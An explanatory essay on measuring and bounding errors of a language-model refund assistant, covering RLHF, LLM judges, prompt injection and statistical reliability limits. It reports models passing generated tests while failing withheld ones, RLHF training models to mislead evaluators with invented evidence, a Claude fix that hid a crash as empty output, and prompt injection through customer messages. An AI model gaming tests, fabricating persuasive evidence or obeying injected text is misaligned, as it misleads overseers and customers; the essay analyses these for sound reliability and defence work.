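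Asking a model to revise its work until it passes can add to the problem. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models revised their patches for 449 programming tasks against tests that another system had generated. The researchers then ran withheld tests that had played no part in the revision. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision raised the number of patches that passed the generated tests from 229 to 251, but the number of those that failed the withheld tests also rose, from 50 to 64. The net increase of 22 therefore consisted of 8 more patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 more that passed only the generated ones. For GPT-4o, the corresponding increases were 9 and 13.

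### Training on approval

Developers also use human approval to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this training could make such answers more common.

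Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. The other model wrote short programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

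The researchers used two different reward models for the questions. One had learned from judgments of similar answers, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs they had no suitable set of ratings, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled the students' own checking. Correctness barely changed, but evaluators approved many more of the wrong outputs:

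| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time checking after training as before, but the outputs had changed. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and contained more believable invented evidence, including statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own few tests, and the programs often passed all of them.

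Later work casts doubt on whether this training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it.

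Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw rewards increase while accuracy fell. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but the original pattern did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. They tested only one of the three arrangements and did not repeat the human evaluation. For the programs, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

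The original researchers defend their setup as realistic in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies shorten texts during training and that people with limited time cannot check long documents either.

Wen and colleagues showed that evaluators can become worse at spotting errors when training changes the outputs. They did not show that this is the normal result of RLHF, and the failed replication makes that claim considerably weaker. The unrealistic part of the experiment may still occur in practice, for example at an airline. A customer who clicks "helpful" under a refund reply has usually not read the policy, so training on those clicks would reward replies for how they read. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on this kind of user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour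 in real products.

### A fix that removed the crash

A mistake can be convincing even to the person who knows the program best. Vendetect, a tool made by Trail of Bits, looks for copied code in two collections of software. A developer who suspected someone had stolen their code ran it. When it crashed, the developer asked Anthropic's model Claude for help.

Claude blamed the crash on a function that calls itself repeatedly, which in Python can exhaust the memory reserved for such calls. It rewrote the function as a loop and submitted the change to Trail of Bits with a detailed explanation. The engineer who reviewed the change, and who had written the original function months before, found the explanation plausible. The crash no longer occurred with the new code.

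But Vendetect's output was now empty, and the program's own tests failed. The original function had been fine, because it never called itself more than a few times on the inputs it received. Two of the developer's files had names that differed only in a capital letter, and macOS normally treats such names as identical. Git, the program that manages the files, had reported an error, and Vendetect had displayed it with technical details that made it look like a fault in Vendetect.

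The crash had at least made it clear to the developer that there was no result. Claude's change replaced that obvious failure with empty output, which from a plagiarism detector could easily pass for a finding that nobody had copied anything. The existing tests caught the mistake as soon as the engineer ran them, so the output was easy to check in this case. A refund assistant has no equivalent set of tests for each new reply.

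### Human experts give no guarantees either

Much of this also applies to people. Doctors, lawyers and refund agents give plausible answers without guaranteeing them, and their colleagues often disagree about what is right. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted. Another study found that patches by novice programmers, like those from repair systems, could pass the tests they were written against but fail others.

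Refund agents' answers aren't guaranteed either, so an airline that required a guarantee would have to dismiss its agents too. But when people decide whether to rely on an expert, they can also consider the expert's training, track record and liability, not just whether the answer sounds right.

A person's training is useful evidence because people know roughly how other people learn. A human agent who can explain the bereavement rule in an exam can usually apply it to a customer who words the question differently. It is harder to generalize from a model's exam results. Badagi and colleagues note that the model with the best score on a coding benchmark may still regularly break a bank's rules for formatting documents. People also keep learning at work, where they pick up knowledge that nobody writes down. Shaw mentions that Ford lost some of this knowledge when it tried to replace people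 with AI, and is now trying to rehire senior engineers.

A model can have a track record, and it could be better than any employee's because the model answers more customers in a month than one agent could in a year. But the airline has to check a fair sample of the answers, not just the ones that led to complaints. The record also applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and documents. A human agent may forget things or grow careless, but is unlikely to change as suddenly as a model that is replaced overnight under the same name.

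Liability gives an expert a reason to look something up before answering, or to admit uncertainty. A negligent lawyer can lose clients, money and the right to practise. A model can lose none of these, and in Moffatt's case the tribunal held the airline responsible. That gives the airline a reason to check replies, though perhaps not a strong one. At 25 dollars an hour, reading all 50,000 replies would cost as much each month as 77 awards the size of Moffatt's. If fewer than 77 customers a month take their cases to a tribunal, the airline would spend more on reviewers than it would save in awards.

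Errors also spread differently with a model than with human staff. A refund agent who misunderstands the deadline misinforms only their own customers, and a colleague may overhear and correct the mistake. A model can give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks. But once somebody notices, correcting one document may fix all later replies, which is faster than retraining a whole office.

Trail of Bits recommends reviewing and testing all of a model's code, as if a junior developer new to the program had written it. In December 2025, the company also judged that models were not close to matching human error rates, but it gave no figures, and models have improved a great deal since. The comparison with a junior developer is still a sensible guide to how much to check. It works less well over time, because a junior developer who had emptied Vendetect's output would probably remember the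 mistake, while a model will use that lesson next time only if somebody has arranged to provide it.

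## Where do security categories fail to fit language models?

An airline that wants to use its assistant's mistakes to improve later replies could start with its existing process for security incidents. Staff typically record the kind of harm, whether anyone has fixed the weakness behind it, and which controls, or protective measures, were in place. This process works well for a stolen password or a server that an attacker knocked offline, but badly when the assistant tells a customer about a refund that does not exist.

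### No leak, no tampering, no outage

Information security traditionally has three goals, which NIST includes in its definition of the field. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. Integrity means that nobody alters or destroys it improperly, and availability means that people can use the system when they need it.

Suppose the assistant invents a rule that customers can claim a bereavement fare after they travel. The reply reveals no private data, and the service keeps running. NIST's glossary entry *integrity* has more than twenty definitions, most of which concern unauthorized or improper changes, but nobody has altered the policy document, the model or the reply on its way to the customer.

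The usual tools for protecting integrity would not reveal a problem either. A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a file, and it will almost certainly change if someone changes the file. Checking it compares the file with an earlier version, but a newly written reply has no earlier version. The airline could add a digital signature to show that the reply came from the assistant and that nobody changed it afterwards, but the signature would be valid even though the refund rule is false.

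In his blog post *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier extends integrity to cover whether data is correct and accurate from collection to deletion, and he counts honest mistakes as failures. He applied this definition to the CrowdStrike crashes in a March 2026 talk, according to *RSAC 2026* (SC Media, 2026). No attacker was involved, but he called the faulty update "definitely an integrity failure" and argued that such failures are security failures when they cause widespread harm.

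Others also use the wider sense. The *integrity* entry in the dictionary of SNIA, a storage industry association, quotes the 2018 edition of the standard ISO/IEC 27000, which defined integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". ISO replaced that edition in July 2026 with one that is no longer a terminology document.

In this sense the invented rule is an integrity failure. A blog post in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "integrity"* divides integrity into four areas: input, processing, storage and context. The invented rule belongs under processing, which concerns whether a system turns inputs into outputs correctly. The system received the customer's question and the right policy but produced a wrong rule.

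The remedies the post recommends for processing failures don't help the airline much, though. One is to verify algorithms formally, which would require an exact specification of a good reply. Another is to protect models cryptographically, which could show that the airline is running the model it chose, but that model invented the rule. The post also recommends monitoring for anomalous behaviour, but an invented rule in good English doesn't look anomalous.

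Schneier's test for a breach is also too strict to be useful here. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) argues that failing to guarantee the integrity of data is a breach even if nobody has tampered with it, just as exposing personal data on a website is a breach even if nobody looks at it. Nobody can guarantee the assistant's replies, so by this test it would be in breach from its first day, and so would an assistant that made a tenth as many errors.

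Satellite navigation defines integrity more practically. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) describes it as a measure of how much trust users can place in the system's information, and includes the ability to warn them in time when they should not use it. An assistant that is occasionally wrong could still have integrity in this sense, as long as it reliably warned customers not to depend on its wrong replies.

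The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) treats invented answers, which it calls confabulation, as a separate risk from information security. It links confabulation to several characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "valid and reliable" and "safe", but not to "secure and resilient". The volume also has a category called information integrity, but that concerns how information circulates in society, including disinformation campaigns.

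The same false sentence can therefore belong in different categories depending on its cause.

| Cause of the false refund rule | Integrity failure in the narrow sense? | In Schneier's sense? | Main category in NIST's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with the stored policy | Yes | Yes | Information security |
| Text in a customer's message worked as an instruction to the model | Debatable | Yes | Information security |
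| The model invented the rule | No | Yes | Confabulation |

The customer may lose the same amount of money in all these cases, and the airline may be unable to tell from the reply which one occurred. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) classes a model's misbehaviour as a security issue if someone provoked it maliciously and as a safety issue otherwise, but traces both to the same unpredictability.

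Some security practitioners have responded by broadening their categories. The software security group OWASP includes misinformation in its list of ten vulnerabilities for language-model applications. The entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, cites the Air Canada case, although that chatbot was probably not a language model, and states that such a failure needs no attacker. Most of the remedies it lists, such as better source documents, human review and user training, are ordinary quality work. Calling the invented rule a vulnerability may get it more attention, but the airline still has to find out how often such errors occur.

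### When "fixed" has a meaning

Security teams usually treat a weakness as open until someone fixes it. This makes sense for SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query many databases. To look up an airline booking, a carelessly written program inserts whatever the customer typed into its query. If the database can interpret part of that text as SQL, it may run that part as a command, and someone typing in the booking reference box could read or change the airline's records.

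Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the customer's text, and sends the text separately. The database takes instructions only from the query and treats the text as a value to search for. This holds for anything a customer could type, including text that no tester has thought of. A reviewer who checks that every query in the program uses parameters can reasonably call the problem fixed.

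The refund assistant has a problem that looks like SQL injection. Its model receives the airline's instructions, the policy and the customer's message together, and may follow something in the message as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the comparison is dangerous. Developers can enforce the separation between instructions and data in a database because it handles them differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no enforced boundary between the airline's words and the customer's.

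Developers can mark the customer's text as data, train the model to prioritise the airline's instructions, or scan messages for suspicious content. David C recommends such measures to make attacks harder, but sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. In an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan also write that the problem might be unsolvable in today's models, which have no way to mark some tokens as having more authority than others. A different kind of model could change that.

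For now, David C wants organisations to manage prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after they have applied safeguards, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. If they cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) of NIST proved that no finite set of guardrails can protect a model against every adversarial prompt. But proving that a failure exists does not show how often it happens or how hard it is to find. For example, the composite number 221 passes a round of the Miller–Rabin test with only 4 of the 218 possible bases. A random base therefore exposes it more than 98% of the time, but someone who could choose the base could make it pass every time.

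The assistant's guardrails might likewise fail very rarely with ordinary customers and much more often with a determined attacker. Vassilev's proof doesn't provide either failure rate. When NIST announced the result, it explained that the proof doesn't show attackers how to cause failures and that developers can still make failures hard to find. Vassilev's goal is to make finding a new failure take more resources than attackers have. A team can still fix a known failure, but it should record only that failure as fixed, not the whole class.

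### A filter that mostly works

Companies also keep lists of their security controls, but a simple checklist records only whether each control is present. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes how Google tries to go further and gain high confidence that its controls enforce its policies and work as intended.

For some controls that is nearly enough. If the assistant's account has no permission to issue payments, it cannot issue one, whatever a customer writes. A filter, however, can make mistakes. Suppose the airline has a second model read every reply and block those that seem to contradict the policy. If 1,000 of the month's 50,000 replies are wrong, a filter that catches 95% of them lets 50 through. If it also blocks 2% of the 49,000 correct replies, it withholds 980 correct answers from customers, which is more than half of all the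 replies it blocks.

On the checklist, this filter would get the same entry as one that catches 60% and lets 400 wrong replies through. Marking it absent would be misleading too, because it stops 950 errors a month. An auditor could grade it instead, but would need evidence of how well it works.

The 95% also depends on who is writing to the assistant. Rescorla considers filters for misuse necessarily imperfect, partly because free-form text is hard to check against a policy. If each attempt to get past the filter had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a patient attacker might do better by learning from the ones that fail.

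### Limiting the damage

According to Rescorla, current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. This applies even when nobody is attacking the model. Rescorla gives the example of a Meta employee working on AI safety whose AI system tried to delete all her messages.

A model acts in this way through tools. It writes a specially formatted request, which an ordinary program called a wrapper reads and carries out. The airline can put limits in the wrapper, where conventional code review and testing work and nothing the model writes can change them. For instance, the wrapper could refuse any refund above 200 dollars and stop paying after 5,000 dollars in a day, leaving the remaining claims to an employee.

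David C would decide how strict the limits should be by considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. David C also takes a simple rule from an online discussion, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant reading Moffatt's message could look up Moffatt's booking and submit a claim, as a customer could on the website, but it could not open other people's bookings or approve the claim.

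The airline should also log messages, replies and tool requests. Attackers will probably need several attempts, so a series of failed requests can be an early warning. Logs also help with ordinary mistakes. If the airline discovers on Friday that the assistant has been misstating the deadline since Monday, it can search for the affected replies and write to those customers before they miss the real deadline. Vassilev adds that "red teams" should keep looking for new failures so that developers can update the guardrails before attackers exploit those failures.

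These measures protect payments better than they protect customers from bad advice. The chatbot in Moffatt's case did not move money or open private records. The harm came from what it wrote, and a customer-service assistant has to be able to write replies. The airline could limit what the model writes by having ordinary code insert the deadline from a database, but the model might still apply the wrong rule to the customer's situation.

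### How much risk remains?

Risk analysts often calculate risk by listing everything that could go wrong and adding up the expected cost:

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of times event i happens per year and cᵢ is the cost each time. An error that costs 100,000 dollars and happens once in ten years adds 10,000 dollars a year to the total.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider this calculation impractical for systems that use language models, because nobody can list all the harmful events or estimate their frequencies, particularly when attackers adapt to the defences. The paper instead recommends choosing from more than 100 strategies that other fields use to manage risk, most of which need no probabilities. With a fail-safe design, for example, the assistant would hand a conversation to an employee whenever something unusual happened. Several different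 filters could each catch what the others miss, and an appeals process would let customers challenge a decision.

This approach makes sense when data is scarce. Engineers build elevators to hold more than the expected load because some loads will be unexpected, and an airline can cap refunds without predicting every way the assistant could fail. So far, there is little evidence of how much the full catalogue of strategies adds. Gutfraind and Bier cite a study by Lin Shi and Gutfraind that applied the catalogue to invented answers in a working system. The study rated 15% of the strategies as highly promising and new to the project, while the team had already considered or adopted another 31%. These figures reflect judgments about the strategies and don't show how many invented answers they prevented.

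A bigger objection is that the strategies give the airline no way to estimate how much risk remains after it has adopted them. If two filters each miss 5% of 1,000 wrong replies, two or three could get past both, or as many as 50. As with the airline's reviewers, the number depends on whether the filters miss the same replies, but the pair counts as multi-layer defence either way. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safeguards can introduce new kinds of failure, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. David C's advice is also hard to follow, because an airline can't decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable without some idea of its size.

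For payments, though, the airline can cap its losses without knowing any probabilities. If the wrapper pays out at most 5,000 dollars a day and employees notice a problem within three days, wrong payments cost at most 15,000 dollars before someone steps in. Gutfraind and Bier list this kind of bounding analysis among the methods AI developers could borrow. The airline still needs assurance that the wrapper works and that its employees will notice in time, but those are familiar problems.

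The same method gives a useless answer for advice. If all 50,000 replies in a month were wrong and each led to an award the size of Moffatt's, the airline would owe about 40.6 million dollars. The real figure is lower, but the airline can't tell how much lower without knowing how often the replies are wrong. Gutfraind and Bier themselves suggest moving towards estimated frequencies as data becomes available. Data about rare attacks may stay scarce, but the airline can get plenty of data about ordinary mistakes by checking a sample of the 50,000 monthly replies and counting the errors.

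## Can a measured failure rate replace a guarantee?

By checking a random sample of replies, the airline can defend a claim about how often replies are wrong, rather than promise that every reply is right. It can claim, with a stated level of confidence, that the share of wrong replies is below a stated limit for a stated operational profile. An operational profile is the mix of inputs a system receives in real use, in this case the questions customers send.

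Engineers made claims about failure rates long before language models existed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard definition of software reliability, which is the probability of operating without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 similarly set limits on the probability of failure.

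### What 300 replies can show

Suppose the airline picks 300 of the month's 50,000 replies at random, and an employee who knows the policy finds nothing wrong with any of them. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that all 300 replies are right is (1 − p)^300. The airline can work out how high p would have to be for a clean sample to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

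With any higher error rate, a sample with no errors would be even less likely. The airline can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows about 500 wrong replies a month. If the employee instead finds three errors, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.6%, or 1,300 wrong replies a month.

This is a limited guarantee about the method, not about any individual reply. If the assumptions hold, at most 5% of such tests will produce a limit below the true rate.

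Lower limits need much larger samples. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the sample sizes for the first three rows below. The reading times assume three minutes per reply.

| Limit claimed with 95% confidence | Replies to check, all correct | Reading time | Wrong replies still allowed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours | 5,000 |
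| 1% | 299 | 15 hours | 500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours | 50 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,500 hours | 5 |

A good assistant can fail these tests, since one that gets a single reply in 10,000 wrong has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 2,995 replies. The airline could instead plan a larger sample that allows a few errors. If it allowed three, about 7,750 replies would be enough to support the 0.1% claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after failures "astronomical", which is too strong for a claim this modest.

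Srivastava would have the airline choose its limit before the test, based on how much risk it can tolerate. Otherwise it may adopt whatever limit the results happen to support. If the airline corrects the prompt after an error, it should draw a new sample rather than keep counting, because the earlier replies came from the old prompt and are not evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do.

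### When another model does the checking

The airline could avoid most of this reading by having a second model judge all 50,000 replies. Suppose the judge flags 4% of them as wrong. Like the filter, it will make mistakes in both directions. The share it flags depends on the true error rate, the judge's detection rate (the share of wrong replies it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of right replies it flags):

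flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the judge detects 70% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the true error rate is 0.02 / 0.68, or about 2.9%. Of the 2,000 replies it flags, about 1,030 are wrong and 970 are right. It misses another 440 wrong replies.

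The uncorrected 4% is too high in this case, but the same judge would underestimate the error rate of an assistant that was wrong more than 6.25% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an apparent improvement in a model may therefore come from the judge's errors.

The correction also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The same 4% of flags implies an error rate of 4.3% if the false-alarm rate is really 1%, but only 1.5% if it is 3%. To measure the judge, employees have to label a set of replies that the judge has also assessed. If they label 2,000 right replies and 100 wrong ones, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% margin of about one percentage point either side of 2.9%.

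If the employees had labelled 2,100 random replies and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 0.7 points. So using this judge makes the first month's estimate less precise. The judge becomes useful if the airline can reuse the measurements of its detection and false-alarm rates in later months, which requires those rates to stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes an alternative that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise.

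No formula can correct the failure rate measured by an automatic check that never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, its automatic check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check's flagged rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate were all zero, so correcting its measured failure rate would mean dividing zero by zero.

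The judging model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the check that could block a release did not use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The scoring form also had no category for cart or order confirmation errors, so the model filed almost all of these under "brand voice". The airline should therefore find out what produces a flag before correcting a flagged rate.

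### From last month to next month

For the month that the sample came from, the limit depends mainly on random selection. Each reply had the same chance of being in the sample, so the limit holds even if errors came in clusters, for example because an outdated document spoiled every reply one afternoon. The limit also depends on the employee judging the replies correctly. If the employee misses a fifth of the errors, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.25% instead of 1%.

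A claim about next month needs more assumptions, one of which is that the mix of questions will stay the same. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of bereavement questions wrong but only 0.5% of the others. If 2% of questions concern bereavement, the overall error rate is about 0.7%. If that share rises to 10%, the overall rate roughly doubles to 1.5%, although the assistant has not changed. At the 2% share, a random sample of 300 replies would include only about six on bereavement, so the airline would learn little about the error rate on those questions unless it sampled them separately.

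The assistant also has to stay the same. Srivastava proposes a register that links each test result to the model, prompt, documents and permissions used, and gives each result an expiry date. A change affects only the results that depend on the changed part. A new model would invalidate the refund test, but perhaps not a test of the payment limit in the wrapper. This is a sensible way to avoid retesting everything, although Srivastava has only worked it through on invented data and leaves its effect on real decisions to future tests.

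Statistical forecasts also usually assume that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite work in which even small departures from independence changed the conclusions considerably. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each begin in a fresh session. In a long conversation, an early misunderstanding can spoil every later reply, so ten replies to one customer are not ten independent tests. The airline could instead count each conversation as one test, which fails if any reply is wrong.

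Random sampling also offers little protection against an adversary, who may find one message that works and send it a thousand times.

Finally, a single error rate treats all wrong replies alike. A reply that names the wrong form is a nuisance, while one that promises a refund could cost a customer hundreds of dollars. Srivastava separates the expected loss per reply into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity, given harm

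If 1% of replies are wrong, one in 20 wrong replies causes a loss, and the average loss is 812 dollars, the expected loss is about 41 cents per reply, or 20,300 dollars a month. This average may not reveal the risk of a rare disaster. Finding no disastrous reply among 300 only shows that such replies probably make up less than 1% of the total, which is too weak a limit. The airline needs a separate, much lower limit for disastrous replies, and other evidence to show that it is met.

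### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

A benchmark score can't replace such a test, although both give a percentage of correct answers. Benchmark designers choose questions to compare models, and have no reason to match the questions one airline receives. A benchmark with equal numbers of bereavement and other questions would give the assistant described above an error rate of 5.25%, more than seven times its rate in ordinary use, and another benchmark could just as easily give a rate that is too low.

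Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores cannot support claims about reliability. Their method groups tasks into domains and subdomains, and weights each by its share of real use. It also uses results in one subdomain, such as coding in Python, to help estimate reliability in related ones, such as coding in C++. The method gives a range of probabilities because the assessor need not commit to one set of starting beliefs. It also estimates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 100 correct replies in a row is only 37%.

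Most benchmarks also give the model one attempt at each task, so their results don't show whether an assistant always fails on the same tenth of questions or fails on any question a tenth of the time. The airline could send the difficult questions to an employee only in the first case.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each task five times. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks using tools. One of their benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26.

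If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure tracks repeatability, not correctness. Outcome consistency was low across the models, even with the temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

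Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The agents usually handled failed tools and changed data formats, but could still fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues, who used a language model to identify violations, found that incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common.

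These results are a better guide than a single score, but they don't give the airline its own failure rate. The 130 runs, five attempts at each of 26 tasks, cover only 26 situations, and newer models have since come out. The airline can copy the method by resending a sample of real questions several times, with different wording.

The airline then has to decide whether to combine its results. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score, but leave safety out so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare, serious violations. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all measures separate and sets a minimum for each before the runs begin. That suits the airline better, because a customer who receives the wrong refund gains nothing from the assistant's consistency on other tasks.

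### The billion-hour problem

Testing alone can support a limit of one wrong reply in a thousand. It cannot support the limits that aviation sets. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, when nobody knows anything else about it. They calculated the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is about even. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, engineers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years. Observing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

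By the same formula, after 300 correct replies and with no other information, the refund assistant has about a 0.6% chance of getting through the next 50,000 without an error. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a limit of one error in a million replies. Showing with 95% confidence that the assistant meets that limit would take about three million correct replies, which is five years of the airline's traffic.

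Finding and repairing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that its developers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each further gain in reliability took proportionally more testing. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running time.

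Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that faster computers had let engineers simulate much longer tests. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulation matches reality and whether the test oracle is right. An airline could have a model write a million refund questions overnight, but it would still need someone to determine the right answers and a reason to think customers ask such questions.

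### Adding confidence in the design

Aircraft makers don't face the billion-hour problem with "no other information", because they have examined the design. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the confidence they gain this way with a feasible amount of testing. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the basic formula. Let a be the probability that the software has no faults that could cause a serious failure, and let q be its chance of failing on each use if it does have such faults. The probability that it survives n uses is

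a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^n

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. If reviewers are 95% confident that the software has no such faults, it has at least a 95% chance of never failing in this way, however long it runs.

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that gives the most pessimistic forecast, given the failures or successes seen so far. Suppose the software has run for 10,000 hours without failing, and the airline industry wants to know the chance that it will run for another 100,000 without failing. With no prior knowledge, that chance is 9%. If the industry was already 95% confident that the software had no faults, the chance is at least 96%, whatever the value of q.

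Manufacturers can build on this in stages. In its first year, a new type has only a few aircraft, so manufacturers need confidence in only perhaps 100,000 hours of operation, which 10,000 hours of testing can provide. If the first year passes without failure, that experience supports a claim about the next year's larger fleet. The engineer Philip Koopman has criticised this bootstrapping when it relies on testing and experience alone, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. They also concede that the earliest passengers bear more risk than later ones, though still within a tolerable limit.

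In the example, 95 of the 96 percentage points come from the prior confidence, so the argument depends mainly on that figure. There is little evidence for it even in conventional engineering. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 similar systems they would expect ever to fail, or by checking the records of systems already in use.

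The difficulty is worse for a language model. The refund assistant almost certainly makes some errors, so *a* is close to zero and the term that does not shrink disappears. Other versions of the method require less from the assessor. Salako and Muhammad let an assessor state only a few beliefs, such as an 80% chance that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. They then find the worst forecast among all the sets of beliefs consistent with those few.

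But the airline would still have to justify the 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it could, because developers have limited control over what a model learns and little ability to inspect the result. An airline that builds on a general-purpose model cannot choose the training data. Good results at another airline would be some evidence, but its customers and policy would be different.

Extra testing cannot always make up for weak prior evidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor who starts with weak evidence eventually becomes less confident as successful runs accumulate. This is because an unbroken run of successes could mean either that the software is reliable or that the tests are so closely related that they all succeed together. An assessor who cannot rule out the second explanation should not keep gaining confidence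 from more of the same tests.

The airline can still claim a limit of one error in a thousand, which needs no prior confidence in the design. But the same approach cannot show that an agent will almost never do something disastrous.

### Estimating events too rare to sample

Nuclear engineers also have to assess events they have rarely or never seen. In probabilistic risk assessment, they trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and combine the probabilities of the steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder for AI. Engineers can calculate a power system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its transformers and breakers and the way they connect. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and an update can change its behaviour.

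They therefore ask assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The assessors trace a path from something the system can do to the people it could harm. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

For example, the airline may worry that its assistant will show one customer another's booking. Assessors might put the chance between one in 100,000 and one in a million replies, or one such reply every two to 20 months. They would record that the estimate assumes the wrapper blocks access to other customers' bookings. An engineer who knew of a gap in that control could then challenge the estimate.

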